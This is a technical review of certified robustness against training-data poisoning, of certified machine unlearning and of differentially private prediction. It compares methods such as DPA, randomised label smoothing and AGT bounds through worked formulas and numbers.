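*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least $m$ clean examples to do a task well, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of $N/m$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. If this is true, DPA and finite aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided they use the most data-efficient learner available. Better guarantees against arbitrary poisoning would then have to come mainly from models that learn from less data.

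### Averaging over random labels

Randomised smoothing protects a prediction by adding random noise and taking the most common answer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applies it to training labels. In principle, the defender flips each label with probability $q$, trains a classifier, records its prediction, and repeats this many times. A few flips by an attacker then make little difference, because the random flips make the clean and poisoned label sets look alike.

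To calculate how much difference they make, Rosenfeld and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With two classes, a label that is the same in both sets adds nothing to it. Each label that the attacker flipped adds $(1 - 2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. If the winning class appears with probability $p$, it remains the winner as long as the number of flipped labels $r$ satisfies

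$$r \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the certificate covers 19 flips when $q = 0.4$ and none when $q = 0.1$. More noise increases the number of flips that a given majority certifies, but it also makes a large majority harder to obtain, since the classifier learns from worse labels.

Retraining thousands of times would be slow, and estimating $p$ from samples would leave some chance of error. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both problems by using a linear classifier that minimises squared error. Its output for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, with weights that depend only on the inputs. It predicts class 1 if the sum is at least ½. Since the random flips are independent, a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability of the opposite answer:

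$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i \alpha_i \tilde{y}_i \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big] \;\le\; \min_{t > 0}\; e^{t/2} \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t \alpha_i \tilde{y}_i}\big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the label after the random flip and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the flips. The result is a guaranteed lower bound on $p$, so the certificate is deterministic even though its derivation uses randomness. A more laborious calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same $p$.

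The restriction to a linear classifier is eased by using features from a deep network as inputs, provided that the attacker's labels did not influence those features. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. Smoothing certified 81.3% of predictions as correct against up to 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, with features that a network had learned without labels, smoothing's certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, less than half the 392 flips at which SS-DPA had the same certified accuracy.

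### Filtering the data and training with noise

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published an early certificate in 2017 for linear models. Their attacker adds examples, and the defender discards outliers before training. Let $C$ be the clean data, $P$ the poisoned examples that survive the filter, and $\mathcal{F}$ the region that the filter accepts. With $L$ for the total loss and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it on $C \cup P$,

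$$\max_{P \subset \mathcal{F}} L(\hat\theta;\, C) \;\le\; \max_{P \subset \mathcal{F}}\, \min_{\theta}\, L(\theta;\, C \cup P)$$

The inequality holds because losses are never negative, so the total loss on the clean data cannot exceed the total loss on the clean and poisoned data combined. For linear models and simple filters, the right-hand side is an optimisation problem that a computer can solve.

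The result limits the loss on the clean training data, and it extends to new data only under the assumption that both come from the same distribution. Levine and Feizi point out that such a guarantee concerns average accuracy and doesn't protect any particular prediction. An attacker could get one loan application approved without violating it. The strength of the bound also depends on the data. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, Steinhardt's group found a set of film reviews much easier to corrupt than image datasets.

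Differentially private training gives another kind of certificate, because an algorithm that barely reacts to one person's record also barely reacts to one poisoned record. Suppose training is private with loss $\epsilon$ and $\delta = 0$, and the final answer is the class that the randomly trained model predicts most often. Changing $n$ records one after another can multiply or divide the probability of each class by at most $e^{n\epsilon}$. If the winner has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the winner stays ahead as long as

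$$n < \frac{1}{2\epsilon} \ln \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the certificate covers 14 records when $\epsilon = 0.1$ but none when $\epsilon = 2$. A useful certificate therefore requires strong privacy, and the noise needed to achieve it usually lowers accuracy. The defender must also estimate the two probabilities by training many models, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

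In 2022, Xie and colleagues used this connection in federated learning, where many users train a shared model without pooling their data. Rose and Oprea trace the idea to Ma and colleagues, who certified overall accuracy in 2019. In 2023, Liu and colleagues extended that result to individual predictions, with a sharper analysis of what happens when several records change at once.

### Treating a wide network as a simpler model

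A very wide neural network changes in a predictable way during training. In the limit of infinite width, it behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training example using a fixed similarity function. This function is called the network's neural tangent kernel.

In 2024, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues used this to replace the network with a support vector machine, a classifier trained by solving a well-understood optimisation problem. A certifier can write down the conditions the trained solution must satisfy, add the attacker's choices as further unknowns, and use a solver to search for the worst case. This avoids following training step by step, which loosens AGT's bounds.

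The group applied the approach to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using information from their neighbours. A poisoned node can therefore affect others directly as well as through training. Sabanayagam and colleagues certified such models against flipped labels in 2025, and a 2026 paper by Gosch and colleagues is part of the same line of work. According to Rose and Oprea's survey, the attacks these two papers cover include poisoned inputs and backdoors.

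These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the kernel only approximates a network of ordinary size, and that the real network may behave differently.

### Attackers who react during training

All the methods so far assume that the attacker alters the dataset before training begins. When a system keeps learning from user feedback, an attacker can watch the model change and choose the next poisoned example in response. In 2025, Bose and colleagues introduced certificates against such adaptive attackers and used them to design more robust learning rules. They illustrated the approach on estimating an average and on two-class classification, so it is still far from applying to the training of large networks.

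When the clean data, their order and all random choices are fixed, an attacker who knows everything in advance can predict each training step, so they gain nothing by waiting. Sosnin and colleagues therefore argue that their setting already includes adaptive attackers. Interval AGT covers these attackers in any case, because it allows a new worst-case choice in each batch. The difference between adaptive and non-adaptive attackers matters when future data are unknown, because AGT's bounds apply to one particular dataset.

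### Combining random samples with noise

Many smoothing methods train models on randomly altered versions of the dataset. In RAB, Weber and colleagues add random noise to every training input. Levine and Feizi report that RAB's largest certificate on 13,007 images of ones and sevens covered a total distortion equivalent to 2 pixels over the entire training set. Bagging, which Jia and colleagues certified, trains each model on a small random sample of the dataset, so most samples contain no poisoned examples. BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, combines random samples with random changes to inputs and labels.

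Each of these methods needed its own proof. Rose and Oprea's 2026 framework handles them together and covers new combinations. It uses the attacker described earlier, who has four separate limits. The defender draws a random sample, adds noise to the sample's inputs and labels and to the test input, trains a model, and repeats.

Let $\nu$ be the distribution of noisy samples from the clean data, and $\nu'$ the distribution after an attack. An $f$-divergence measures the distance between them as

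$$D_f(\nu' \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{d\nu'}{d\nu}\right)\right]$$

where the fraction compares how likely each outcome is under the two distributions, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Different choices of $f$ give different measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rose and Oprea calculate an upper limit $\tau$ on this distance over all permitted attacks. They then look for the worst vote shares within distance $\tau$ of the original ones. If the winner still leads, the prediction is certified.

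One can find $\tau$ by grouping the possible samples, for instance by how many corrupted examples they contain. If a share $\beta_i$ of samples falls into group $i$ and the attack can shift those samples by at most $\delta_i$, then $\tau = \sum_i \beta_i \delta_i$ is a valid limit.

Suppose each model trains on 10 examples drawn with replacement from 1,000, and the attacker has replaced 5 of the 1,000. About 95.1% of samples then contain no corrupted example, so at most 4.9% of the votes can change. A lead of 70% to 20% shrinks at worst to 65.1% against 24.9%, and the leading class would still win with up to 28 replaced examples. This calculation treats every sample with a corrupted example as lost. If the attacker can make only small changes, added noise partly hides them, which lowers $\delta_i$ and strengthens this certificate but not DPA's.

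Rose and Oprea report the first certificates for bagging with Laplace, Gaussian or uniform noise against attackers whose changes have a general distance limit. Like other methods that estimate vote shares by sampling, theirs requires the defender to train many models, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

### The comparison on handwritten digits

In the label-flipping test on MNIST by Sosnin and colleagues, an ensemble of 3,000 models beat AGT at every budget, and AGT beat label smoothing only for small numbers of flips. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the curves for the two rival methods come from their original papers, which used different models and features. AGT used 32 principal components, while smoothing used 30 components from a different technique. The ensemble's curve is labelled DPA but appears to show SS-DPA, as its source figure does in the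 available version of Levine and Feizi's paper. The ensemble used features from a deep network trained on all the digits without labels, so some of its advantage may come from better features rather than from voting. Running all three methods on the same features would show how much.

The difference in training time is also somewhat smaller than Sosnin and colleagues suggest. They give about 20 hours for the ensemble, or 0.4 minutes per model, against a few seconds for AGT. Levine and Feizi report 0.16 minutes per model for SS-DPA and 0.27 for DPA, or about 8 and 13.5 hours in total on a single graphics processor, excluding SS-DPA's one-time feature learning. The models can also train in parallel. Even so, AGT remains thousands of times faster, and the ensemble must store 3,000 models and run all of them for each prediction.

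### Building a robust learner or analysing a given one

On present evidence, voting is the better choice for someone who is free to pick the training method and mainly wants protection against arbitrary poisoning. DPA works with any repeatable classifier, including deep networks, and training each model for longer doesn't weaken its guarantee, whereas longer training does weaken AGT's bounds.

A DPA certificate, however, applies only to the ensemble, not to a single model trained on all the data, such as one that a hospital already uses. AGT analyses a particular training run, and Sosnin and colleagues say that they did not set out to produce a robust learning algorithm. Their method also handles regression and can take advantage of limits on how far each example may change. The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether the defender may replace the model.

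The two approaches could be combined. In the earlier vote on the digit 7, an attacker had to change 110 votes to win. If AGT proved that each model's vote withstands any single altered example in its group, changing each vote would take at least two altered examples, so the attacker would need at least 220 altered examples. Sosnin and colleagues suggest this combination for future research, but none of their papers tests it. One obstacle is that voting works best with many small groups, but AGT's intervals become loose when one altered example makes up a large share of a batch.

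The table compares the methods that certify a finished model or ensemble.

| Method | Attacker | Change to training | Main cost | Guarantee | Largest task or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGT with intervals | Bounded changes or substitutions | Clipping for substitutions; short runs and large batches in practice | About 1.3 to 10 times ordinary training | Deterministic | 2.05 million electricity readings; 97,477 retinal scans |
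| DPA and its extensions | Any insertions or deletions | Many models on separate or overlapping groups | Up to thousands of models to train, store and run | Deterministic | 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs; traffic signs in 43 classes |
| Label smoothing | Label flips | Linear classifier on features learned without the suspect labels | Close to ordinary classification | Deterministic | 60,000 MNIST digits; 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs |
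| Filtering bounds | Added examples that pass the filter | Outlier removal and a linear model | An optimisation problem | Statistical, for average accuracy | Image and film-review classification |
| Private training | A limited number of changed records or users | Noise during training | Many training runs | Probabilistic | Federated learning |
| Kernel certificates | Changed inputs or labels, and backdoors | Very wide networks | An optimisation problem | Deterministic only at infinite width | Graph neural networks |
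| $f$-divergence framework | Separate limits on number, inputs, labels and triggers | Random samples with added noise | Many training runs | Probabilistic | Classifiers trained by bagging with noise |

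## What can the bounds prove about deleting training data?

AGT can prove that some of a model's answers would stay the same if its owner deleted up to $n$ training points and retrained. AGT does not remove anything from the model. A company could use such proofs to keep answering queries while deletion requests accumulate, then retrain once for many requests.

### What counts as deletion

Removing a record's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the record from a database, because the record, like a poisoned example, affected every later training step. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data removes that influence, but if a run takes two days and a deletion request arrives every day, a company that retrains for each request can't keep up.

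*Exact unlearning* requires the same result as retraining without the deleted points or, if training is random, the same probability distribution over results. *Approximate unlearning* only requires the two distributions to be close, and *certified unlearning* adds a proof of how close they are. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the points to delete and $U$ the unlearning algorithm, which receives the trained model, the dataset and $\mathcal{S}$. In the definition that Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use, $U$ provides $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if some reference algorithm $\bar{M}$, which never sees $\mathcal{S}$, satisfies

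$$\Pr[U(M(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{S}) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[\bar{M}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \in O] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\bar{M}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[U(M(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{S}) \in O] + \delta$$

for every set $O$ of possible models. As in differential privacy, a small $\epsilon$ means a strong guarantee. The reference algorithm can be ordinary retraining, but it doesn't have to be. Koloskova and colleagues mostly compare with their own unlearning procedure, applied to a model that never saw $\mathcal{S}$. The definition also doesn't require a useful result: an algorithm that sets every parameter to zero satisfies it perfectly.

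Differentially private training satisfies the definition without further work, but its privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of deleted records. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ per record, a hundred deletions give a loss of 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to about 22,000.

### Retraining one shard or correcting the parameters

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. It splits the data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions, much as the voting defence DPA does. A deleted record influenced only one model, so only that model needs retraining. SISA also adds each model's training data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the deleted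 record was added.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires at most about a twentieth of the computation of a full training run. The benefit shrinks when requests come in batches, since 20 random requests affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average. More shards would reduce the retraining, but each model would then have less training data.

Influence-function methods correct the parameters directly. At the minimum of the total loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing an example with gradient $g$ leaves a total of $-g$, and one step of Newton's method estimates where the new minimum lies:

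$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta + H^{-1} g$$

Here $H$ holds the second derivatives of the remaining loss. Suppose a model predicts a single number $w$ for the labels 1, 2 and 6 and minimises the squared error, so $w = 3$. The gradient of the third example is $2(3 - 6) = -6$, and $H = 4$. Removing this example gives $w = 3 - 1.5 = 1.5$, which is exactly the average of 1 and 2.

The answer is exact because squared error makes this loss a parabola. For other convex losses, Guo and colleagues showed in 2019 that random noise can hide the remaining error, which gives a certificate. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the gradients don't cancel. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, where the correction can point the wrong way, and retraining might reach a different minimum. Sosnin and colleagues cite 2020 work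 by Basu and colleagues as evidence that certificates based on influence functions can be inaccurate for such models.

They also object that certified unlearning usually bounds the distance between two sets of parameters, which doesn't directly show whether the two models give the same answers.

### What AGT adds

AGT addresses the answers. If a prediction for input $x$ is certified stable under the removal model, then

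$$f\big(x, M(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S})\big) = f\big(x, M(\mathcal{D})\big) \quad \text{for every } \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{D} \text{ with } |\mathcal{S}| \le n$$

The company doesn't need to know in advance who will ask for deletion. AGT also doesn't have to allow for unknown new data, since it only leaves out gradients that it has already bounded. In a half-moons test with 3,000 points, removal gave the tightest bounds of the four kinds of change that Sosnin and colleagues compared. They class the method as neither exact nor approximate unlearning, because it doesn't change the model.

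### Keeping a service online

Suppose a company trains the retinal-scan classifier with a removal budget of 50 and stores the model and its parameter box. For each new scan, it computes a score from the model and a range of scores from the box. For one scan, the range is 0.3 to 1.9, so the answer "disease" is certified stable. When the first deletion request arrives, the company erases the record from its files and counts the request against the budget. It can still give the certified answer, because a model retrained without that record would give it too. The same holds for any combination of up to 50 requests.

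Another scan's score lies between −0.2 and 1.1, so retraining might change the answer. Sosnin and colleagues' proposal covers only the case where every query has a certificate, so it doesn't address this scan. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) considers two options: releasing the answer without a guarantee, or training the model with differential privacy so that a weaker guarantee applies. The company could also send the scan to a doctor or hold the query until it has retrained.

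It could reduce such cases by computing separate boxes for budgets of, say, 10, 25 and 50. After eight requests, it could use the box for 10, which certifies more answers than the box for 50.

The 51st deletion request ends the guarantee for all answers, including those certified before it. The company therefore has to start retraining well before that point. A new AGT run on the remaining data produces a new box and restarts the count.

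In the first version of their paper, whose title also named unlearning, Wicker and colleagues argued that AGT takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and therefore less than retraining when there are at least four requests. That comparison assumes a separate retraining run for each request. A company that collects 50 requests before retraining needs only one ordinary run. AGT takes more computation than that, but it lets the company justify its certified answers while it waits to retrain.

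Waiting is a particular problem for SISA, which takes a model offline while it retrains. Wicker and colleagues point out that an attacker could shut down the whole ensemble by submitting many deletion requests at once. With 100 shards, it would take about 520 random requests on average to affect every model. If AGT gave each model a budget of 50 removals, the attacker would need about 7,000 requests to exceed every budget, though until then the models could give only their certified answers. Wicker and colleagues' formula, $kd \log(kd)$ for $d$ models with a budget of $k$ each, gives about 43,000 requests, which overstates the gain.

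An ensemble that votes has some protection even without AGT because, as in DPA, a few models cannot overturn a clear majority.

### Does an unchanged answer protect the person who left?

Even if a system has certificates for all queries, a deleted record has still influenced the stored parameters, and an employee or a thief with access to them might be able to extract information about it. Sosnin and colleagues' claim that such a system could stay online "with no risk to user data privacy" is therefore too strong. Wicker and colleagues note that a model that has memorised personal data could itself count as personal data under European law, so a certificate about the model's answers does not settle whether keeping the model satisfies a deletion request.

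If the service reports "disease, 93% confidence", the certificate may cover the class but not the percentage, which could change when a record is deleted. Wicker and colleagues limit their strict notion of an unchanged prediction to classes and rounded numbers for this reason. Refusals can also reveal something about the deleted record, because whether the service refuses a query depends on the parameter box, which AGT computed with that record included.

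The certificate refers to retraining with the same seed and batch order, and leaving each deleted point's place in its batch empty. A run with a new seed might give a different answer even if no data had been deleted. Fixing the seed and batch order makes the claim precise, because each set of deletions then leads to exactly one retrained model.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Thudi and colleagues, shows that different data can produce the same parameters. For the model that predicts a single number $w$, a batch with the labels 1 and 3 gives the same update as a batch with two labels of 2. If someone asked the company to delete the 3, it could leave the model unchanged and present a training log with the second batch instead, since that log would lead to exactly the same parameters. Thudi and colleagues call such cases forging examples.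 They conclude that "training without the point" is a faulty definition as it stands, and that unlearning has to refer to an algorithm whose use an outsider can audit.

AGT's claim is already of this kind, since anyone with the data, the seed and the settings can recompute the box. But the data must include the deleted records. Once the company has erased them, an auditor can no longer check the certificate, so any audit would have to take place before the first deletion. The company also can't compute a new box for a larger budget on the original dataset after erasing them.

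**Requests that depend on answers.** People may ask for their data to be deleted because of the model's output, for example after a rejected loan application. This is a problem for probabilistic guarantees, which compare two distributions for a set $\mathcal{S}$ chosen without knowledge of the random outcome. Koloskova and colleagues say their definition supports a sequence of requests as long as they are non-adaptive, meaning that they do not depend on earlier results.

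AGT's certificate holds for every set of up to $n$ points, so it doesn't matter how people choose which points to delete. If users have seen only certified answers, they would have seen the same answers, and made any resulting deletion requests, even if the model had been trained without the deleted data. This argument is weaker if users also see refusals or confidence scores, because the deleted data may have affected those.

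### Experiments on removal

In the first version of their paper, Wicker and colleagues tested removal on four tasks. The simplest used 3,000 points from two clusters and a network with 512 hidden neurons. With a budget of five removals, AGT certified nearly the whole plane. In a later version of the paper, AGT certified most points for budgets up to about 150, or 5% of the data. Results were weaker when the clusters overlapped, because more points lay near the boundary.

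The largest task was to predict which American Express customers would default, using about 5.5 million records. The researchers looked for the smallest batch size that would certify at least 95% of test predictions against 50 removals. A network with four layers needed batches of more than one million records, so its single pass through the data took only about five gradient steps. They did not consider how such large batches affect accuracy, so the result shows only that certification is possible at this scale.

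In the retinal scan experiment, the last part of a network was fine-tuned on data that included the drusen scans. For small budgets, AGT certified well over 90% of predictions at every clipping level, but accuracy on drusen ranged from about 55% to over 95%. The strictest clipping gave the strongest certificates, but the model learned almost nothing from the new scans.

For the fourth task, the language model GPT-2 turned 40,000 film reviews into lists of numbers, and a small network learned to classify them as positive or negative. Accuracy reached nearly 80%, and AGT again certified over 90% of predictions for small budgets. The network trained for 125 passes, much longer than in the poisoning experiments. But the learning rate fell so steeply that the 250 steps add up to only one to three steps at the starting rate, depending on whether the rate fell after each step or each pass. The share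 of certified predictions still declined as training continued.

A later version dropped unlearning from the title, moved most of these results to an appendix and focused on private prediction. It also reported that, at similar certification rates, AGT could allow up to five times as many changed records for unlearning as for privacy on the retinal scans, and about twice as many on the reviews. The privacy bounds are looser because they also have to cover added records. The 2025 paper on AGT describes the online service but doesn't test it.

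### Methods that change the model

Koloskova and colleagues do alter the parameters. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, first shrinks the trained parameter vector to a length of at most $C_0$. It then takes $T$ training steps on the remaining data:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\big(\text{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda \theta^{(t)}\big) + \xi_t$$

Clipping limits the length of the gradient $g_t$ to $C_1$, the term with $\lambda$ pulls the parameters towards zero, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. With $\lambda = 0$, a sufficient noise variance for each parameter is

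$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 T}\,\big(C_0 + \alpha C_1 T\big)^2$$

The first term in the bracket accounts for the difference between a starting model trained on the deleted data and one trained without it. The second accounts for how much the clipped gradients could add to that difference in $T$ steps. The noise needed per step is smallest at $T = C_0/(\alpha C_1)$, because with fewer steps there are fewer additions of noise to mask the initial difference, and with more steps the gradients can add too much to it. The proof holds for any loss function and any way of training the original model. A second version clips the parameters at every step instead of the gradients.

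The main test deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10, about 5,000 photographs, from a network with 20,000 parameters, at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. After fewer than 100 noisy steps, training continued normally. The table gives the number of passes through the data needed to reach each accuracy. The third column shows results for a simpler method that adds all the noise at once.

| Target accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning, gradients clipped | Noisy fine-tuning, parameters clipped |
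|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Koloskova and colleagues suggest that the method is faster than retraining because some useful information from the original model survives, but their own guarantee implies that this information can help only a little. The proof depends only on the length of the starting model's parameter vector, so it also covers an untrained network with all parameters at zero. If noisy fine-tuning from the trained model reached a target in 99 of 100 runs, the same procedure from the zero network would have to reach it in at least 97. In one run they describe, each step also halved the old parameters, which reduced the original values about a billionfold over 30 steps. The method may be faster because the noise provides a better starting point than the usual one. Running the procedure from an untrained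 network would test this.

The savings were smaller when the researchers trained only the last layers of a larger network pretrained on public images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes and retraining in 34. Differentially private training stayed below 20% for all 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee of $\epsilon = 50$. Koloskova and colleagues also expect difficulties with very large models, because the total noise grows with the number of parameters.

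*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), by Mu and Klabjan, returns to an earlier point in training, continues from there on the remaining data and adds noise to the result. The method works for non-convex losses and needs only gradients, not the second derivatives that influence functions require. Going back to the start would be full retraining and would need no noise. A later starting point saves computation, but by then the deleted data have already changed the parameters, and each further step can widen the gap from the parameters that full retraining would produce.

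If the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two models, one training step can multiply that distance by up to $1 + \alpha L$. The same worst-case growth loosens AGT's intervals. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the noise that Rewind-to-Delete needs grows exponentially with $L$, which can make the method impractical. They also say the method requires noise during the original training, whereas *Rewind-to-Delete* presents it as suitable for pretrained models. The disagreement may only be about whether noise added to a finished model counts as part of its training.

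Both methods protect against someone who inspects the new parameters, which AGT's removal certificates do not. However, the two methods give probabilistic guarantees and do not ensure that any particular answer stays the same. A company could rely on AGT's certificates until its next scheduled update and then use one of these methods to change the parameters. The old box would not cover the updated model, so the company would need new bounds before it could certify answers again. Full retraining with AGT would provide both the new model and its bounds.

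## How does a proof that a prediction is stable give differential privacy?

AGT's bounds can also help with private prediction, in which a company keeps its model secret and adds random noise to the model's answers to make them differentially private. If the bounds show that no small change to the training data could alter an answer, that answer reveals little about any one person and can be given with less noise. But the amount of noise then depends on private data, so it could also reveal something about that data.

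### Three measures of sensitivity

Let $F(\mathcal{D}) = f(x, M(\mathcal{D}))$ be the answer, 0 or 1, that a model trained on $\mathcal{D}$ gives to a fixed query $x$. Write $A \sim B$ for two datasets that differ by the substitution of one record. The *global sensitivity* is the largest change that one substitution can cause in any dataset:

$$GS = \max_{A \sim B} |F(A) - F(B)|$$

For a 0/1 answer, the global sensitivity $GS$ is 1. The standard response mechanism draws noise $z$ from a Laplace distribution with scale $GS/\epsilon$ and returns 1 if $F(\mathcal{D}) + z > 0.5$, and 0 otherwise. The density of this noise is proportional to $e^{-\epsilon|z|}$, so changing the answer by 1 multiplies the probability of either outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$. The noise flips the answer with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\epsilon/2}$, which is 18.4% at a privacy loss of $\epsilon = 2$. The scale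 of the noise is the same however far the query is from the decision boundary.

The *local sensitivity* considers only the dataset that the company actually has:

$$LS(\mathcal{D}) = \max_{\mathcal{D}' \sim \mathcal{D}} |F(\mathcal{D}) - F(\mathcal{D}')|$$

The local sensitivity is zero if no single substitution can change the answer, but publishing the answer without noise in that case can still reveal someone's data. Suppose a simple model answers 1 if at least 50 training records contain some genetic marker, and 0 otherwise. With 48 such records, one substitution can raise the count only to 49, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the service always answers 0. With 49, one substitution can change the answer, so the local sensitivity is 1 and the service adds noise, which makes it answer 1 about 18% of the time. Someone who knows every record but one, and has counted 48 markers, would learn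 from a 1 that the last person also has the marker.

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith solved this problem in 2007 with *smooth sensitivity*, which also takes nearby datasets into account but gives them less weight the farther away they are:

$$SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D}) = \max_{n \ge 0}\; e^{-\beta n} A^n(\mathcal{D}), \qquad A^n(\mathcal{D}) = \max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \text{ within } n \text{ substitutions of } \mathcal{D}} LS(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})$$

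The number $\beta$ sets how fast the weight falls. In the marker example, the smooth sensitivity is 1 at a count of 49, $e^{-\beta}$ at 48 and $e^{-2\beta}$ at 47, so the noise now shrinks gradually as the count moves away from the threshold.

This holds in general. If $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are neighbours, any dataset within $n$ substitutions of $\mathcal{D}$ is within $n + 1$ of $\mathcal{D}'$. Therefore $A^n(\mathcal{D}) \le A^{n+1}(\mathcal{D}')$, and

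$$SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D}) \le e^{\beta}\, SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D}')$$

One person's record can thus change the smooth sensitivity by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$.

Sosnin and colleagues start the maximum at $n = 1$ instead of $n = 0$. This is a small mistake, because it would give the dataset with 49 markers a smooth sensitivity of $e^{-\beta}$, less than its local sensitivity of 1.

### From a certificate to a bound on smooth sensitivity

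Computing smooth sensitivity exactly would mean retraining on a vast number of datasets. A stability certificate gives an upper bound without any retraining. If the answer is certified stable under $n'$ substitutions, then

$$SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D}) \le e^{-\beta n'}$$

To prove this, take any dataset $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ within $n' - 1$ substitutions of $\mathcal{D}$. All its neighbours are within $n'$ substitutions of $\mathcal{D}$, so the certificate guarantees the same answer for $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ and all its neighbours. Therefore $LS(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) = 0$, and $A^n(\mathcal{D}) = 0$ for every $n$ below $n'$. For $n \ge n'$, the local sensitivity of a 0/1 answer is at most 1, so the largest possible term is $e^{-\beta n'}$.

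The bound is exact in the marker example. At a count of 48, the answer is stable under one substitution but not two, and the smooth sensitivity is $e^{-\beta}$.

In a preprint, Wicker and colleagues used the smaller value $e^{-2\beta(n'+1)}$. At a count of 48 this gives $e^{-4\beta}$, which is less than the true smooth sensitivity, so it is not a valid upper bound. Sosnin and colleagues use the correct exponent in their later paper. With $\beta = 1/3$ and $n' = 15$, the correct bound is about 290 times the preprint's.

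### How much noise the certificate saves

Smooth sensitivity requires a suitable noise distribution. One option is Cauchy noise, which has a bell-shaped density but produces extreme values far more often than Laplace noise. With scale $c$, its density is

$$h_c(z) = \frac{c}{\pi (c^2 + z^2)}, \qquad c = \frac{6\, SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D})}{\epsilon}, \qquad \beta \le \frac{\epsilon}{6}$$

Adding the noise gives differential privacy with loss $\epsilon$ and $\delta = 0$. Noise of scale $c$ flips a 0/1 answer with probability $\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(2c)$. At $\epsilon = 2$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the scale is $c = 3e^{-n'/3}$ when the company uses the certified bound.

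| Certified substitutions $n'$ | Bound on smooth sensitivity | Cauchy scale | Chance of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 44.7% |
| 3 | 0.368 | 1.10 | 36.5% |
| 6 | 0.135 | 0.406 | 21.7% |
| 7 | 0.097 | 0.291 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 0.0067 | 0.020 | 1.3% |

Ordinary Laplace noise flips 18.4% of answers at the same privacy loss, so the certificate lowers the flip rate only when $n'$ is at least 7. At $n' = 15$, the flip rate with a certificate is one-fourteenth of the Laplace rate. A query without a certificate gets an answer little better than a random guess.

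A second option uses Laplace noise with scale $2\,SS^{\beta}(\mathcal{D})/\epsilon$, but it needs $\delta > 0$ and a smaller $\beta$:

$$\beta \le \frac{\epsilon}{2\ln(2/\delta)}$$

For Laplace noise with $\epsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\beta$ is at most 0.082, so the bound on smooth sensitivity shrinks about four times more slowly as $n'$ grows than it does for Cauchy noise. Laplace noise helps only when $n'$ is at least 9, and it flips 9.1% of answers at $n' = 15$. By $n' = 40$, it flips fewer answers than Cauchy noise because it rarely takes extreme values.

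### Does the amount of noise leak data?

An upper bound on smooth sensitivity can set the noise only if the bound itself changes slowly between neighbouring datasets, as smooth sensitivity does. Sosnin and colleagues omit this condition and incorrectly state that any upper bound can be used. The bound $e^{-\beta n'}$ meets the condition if substituting one record changes the certified $n'$ by at most one.

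The true stability limit always has this property, but AGT's bounds are loose, and they might be looser for one dataset than for its neighbour. Suppose a query is certified for 15 substitutions on $\mathcal{D}$ but only 5 on $\mathcal{D}'$, where its true limit is at least 14. At $\epsilon = 2$, the service flips the answer 1.3% of the time on $\mathcal{D}$ and 27% of the time on $\mathcal{D}'$. The flipped answer is 21 times as likely on $\mathcal{D}'$, but the privacy guarantee allows a factor of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

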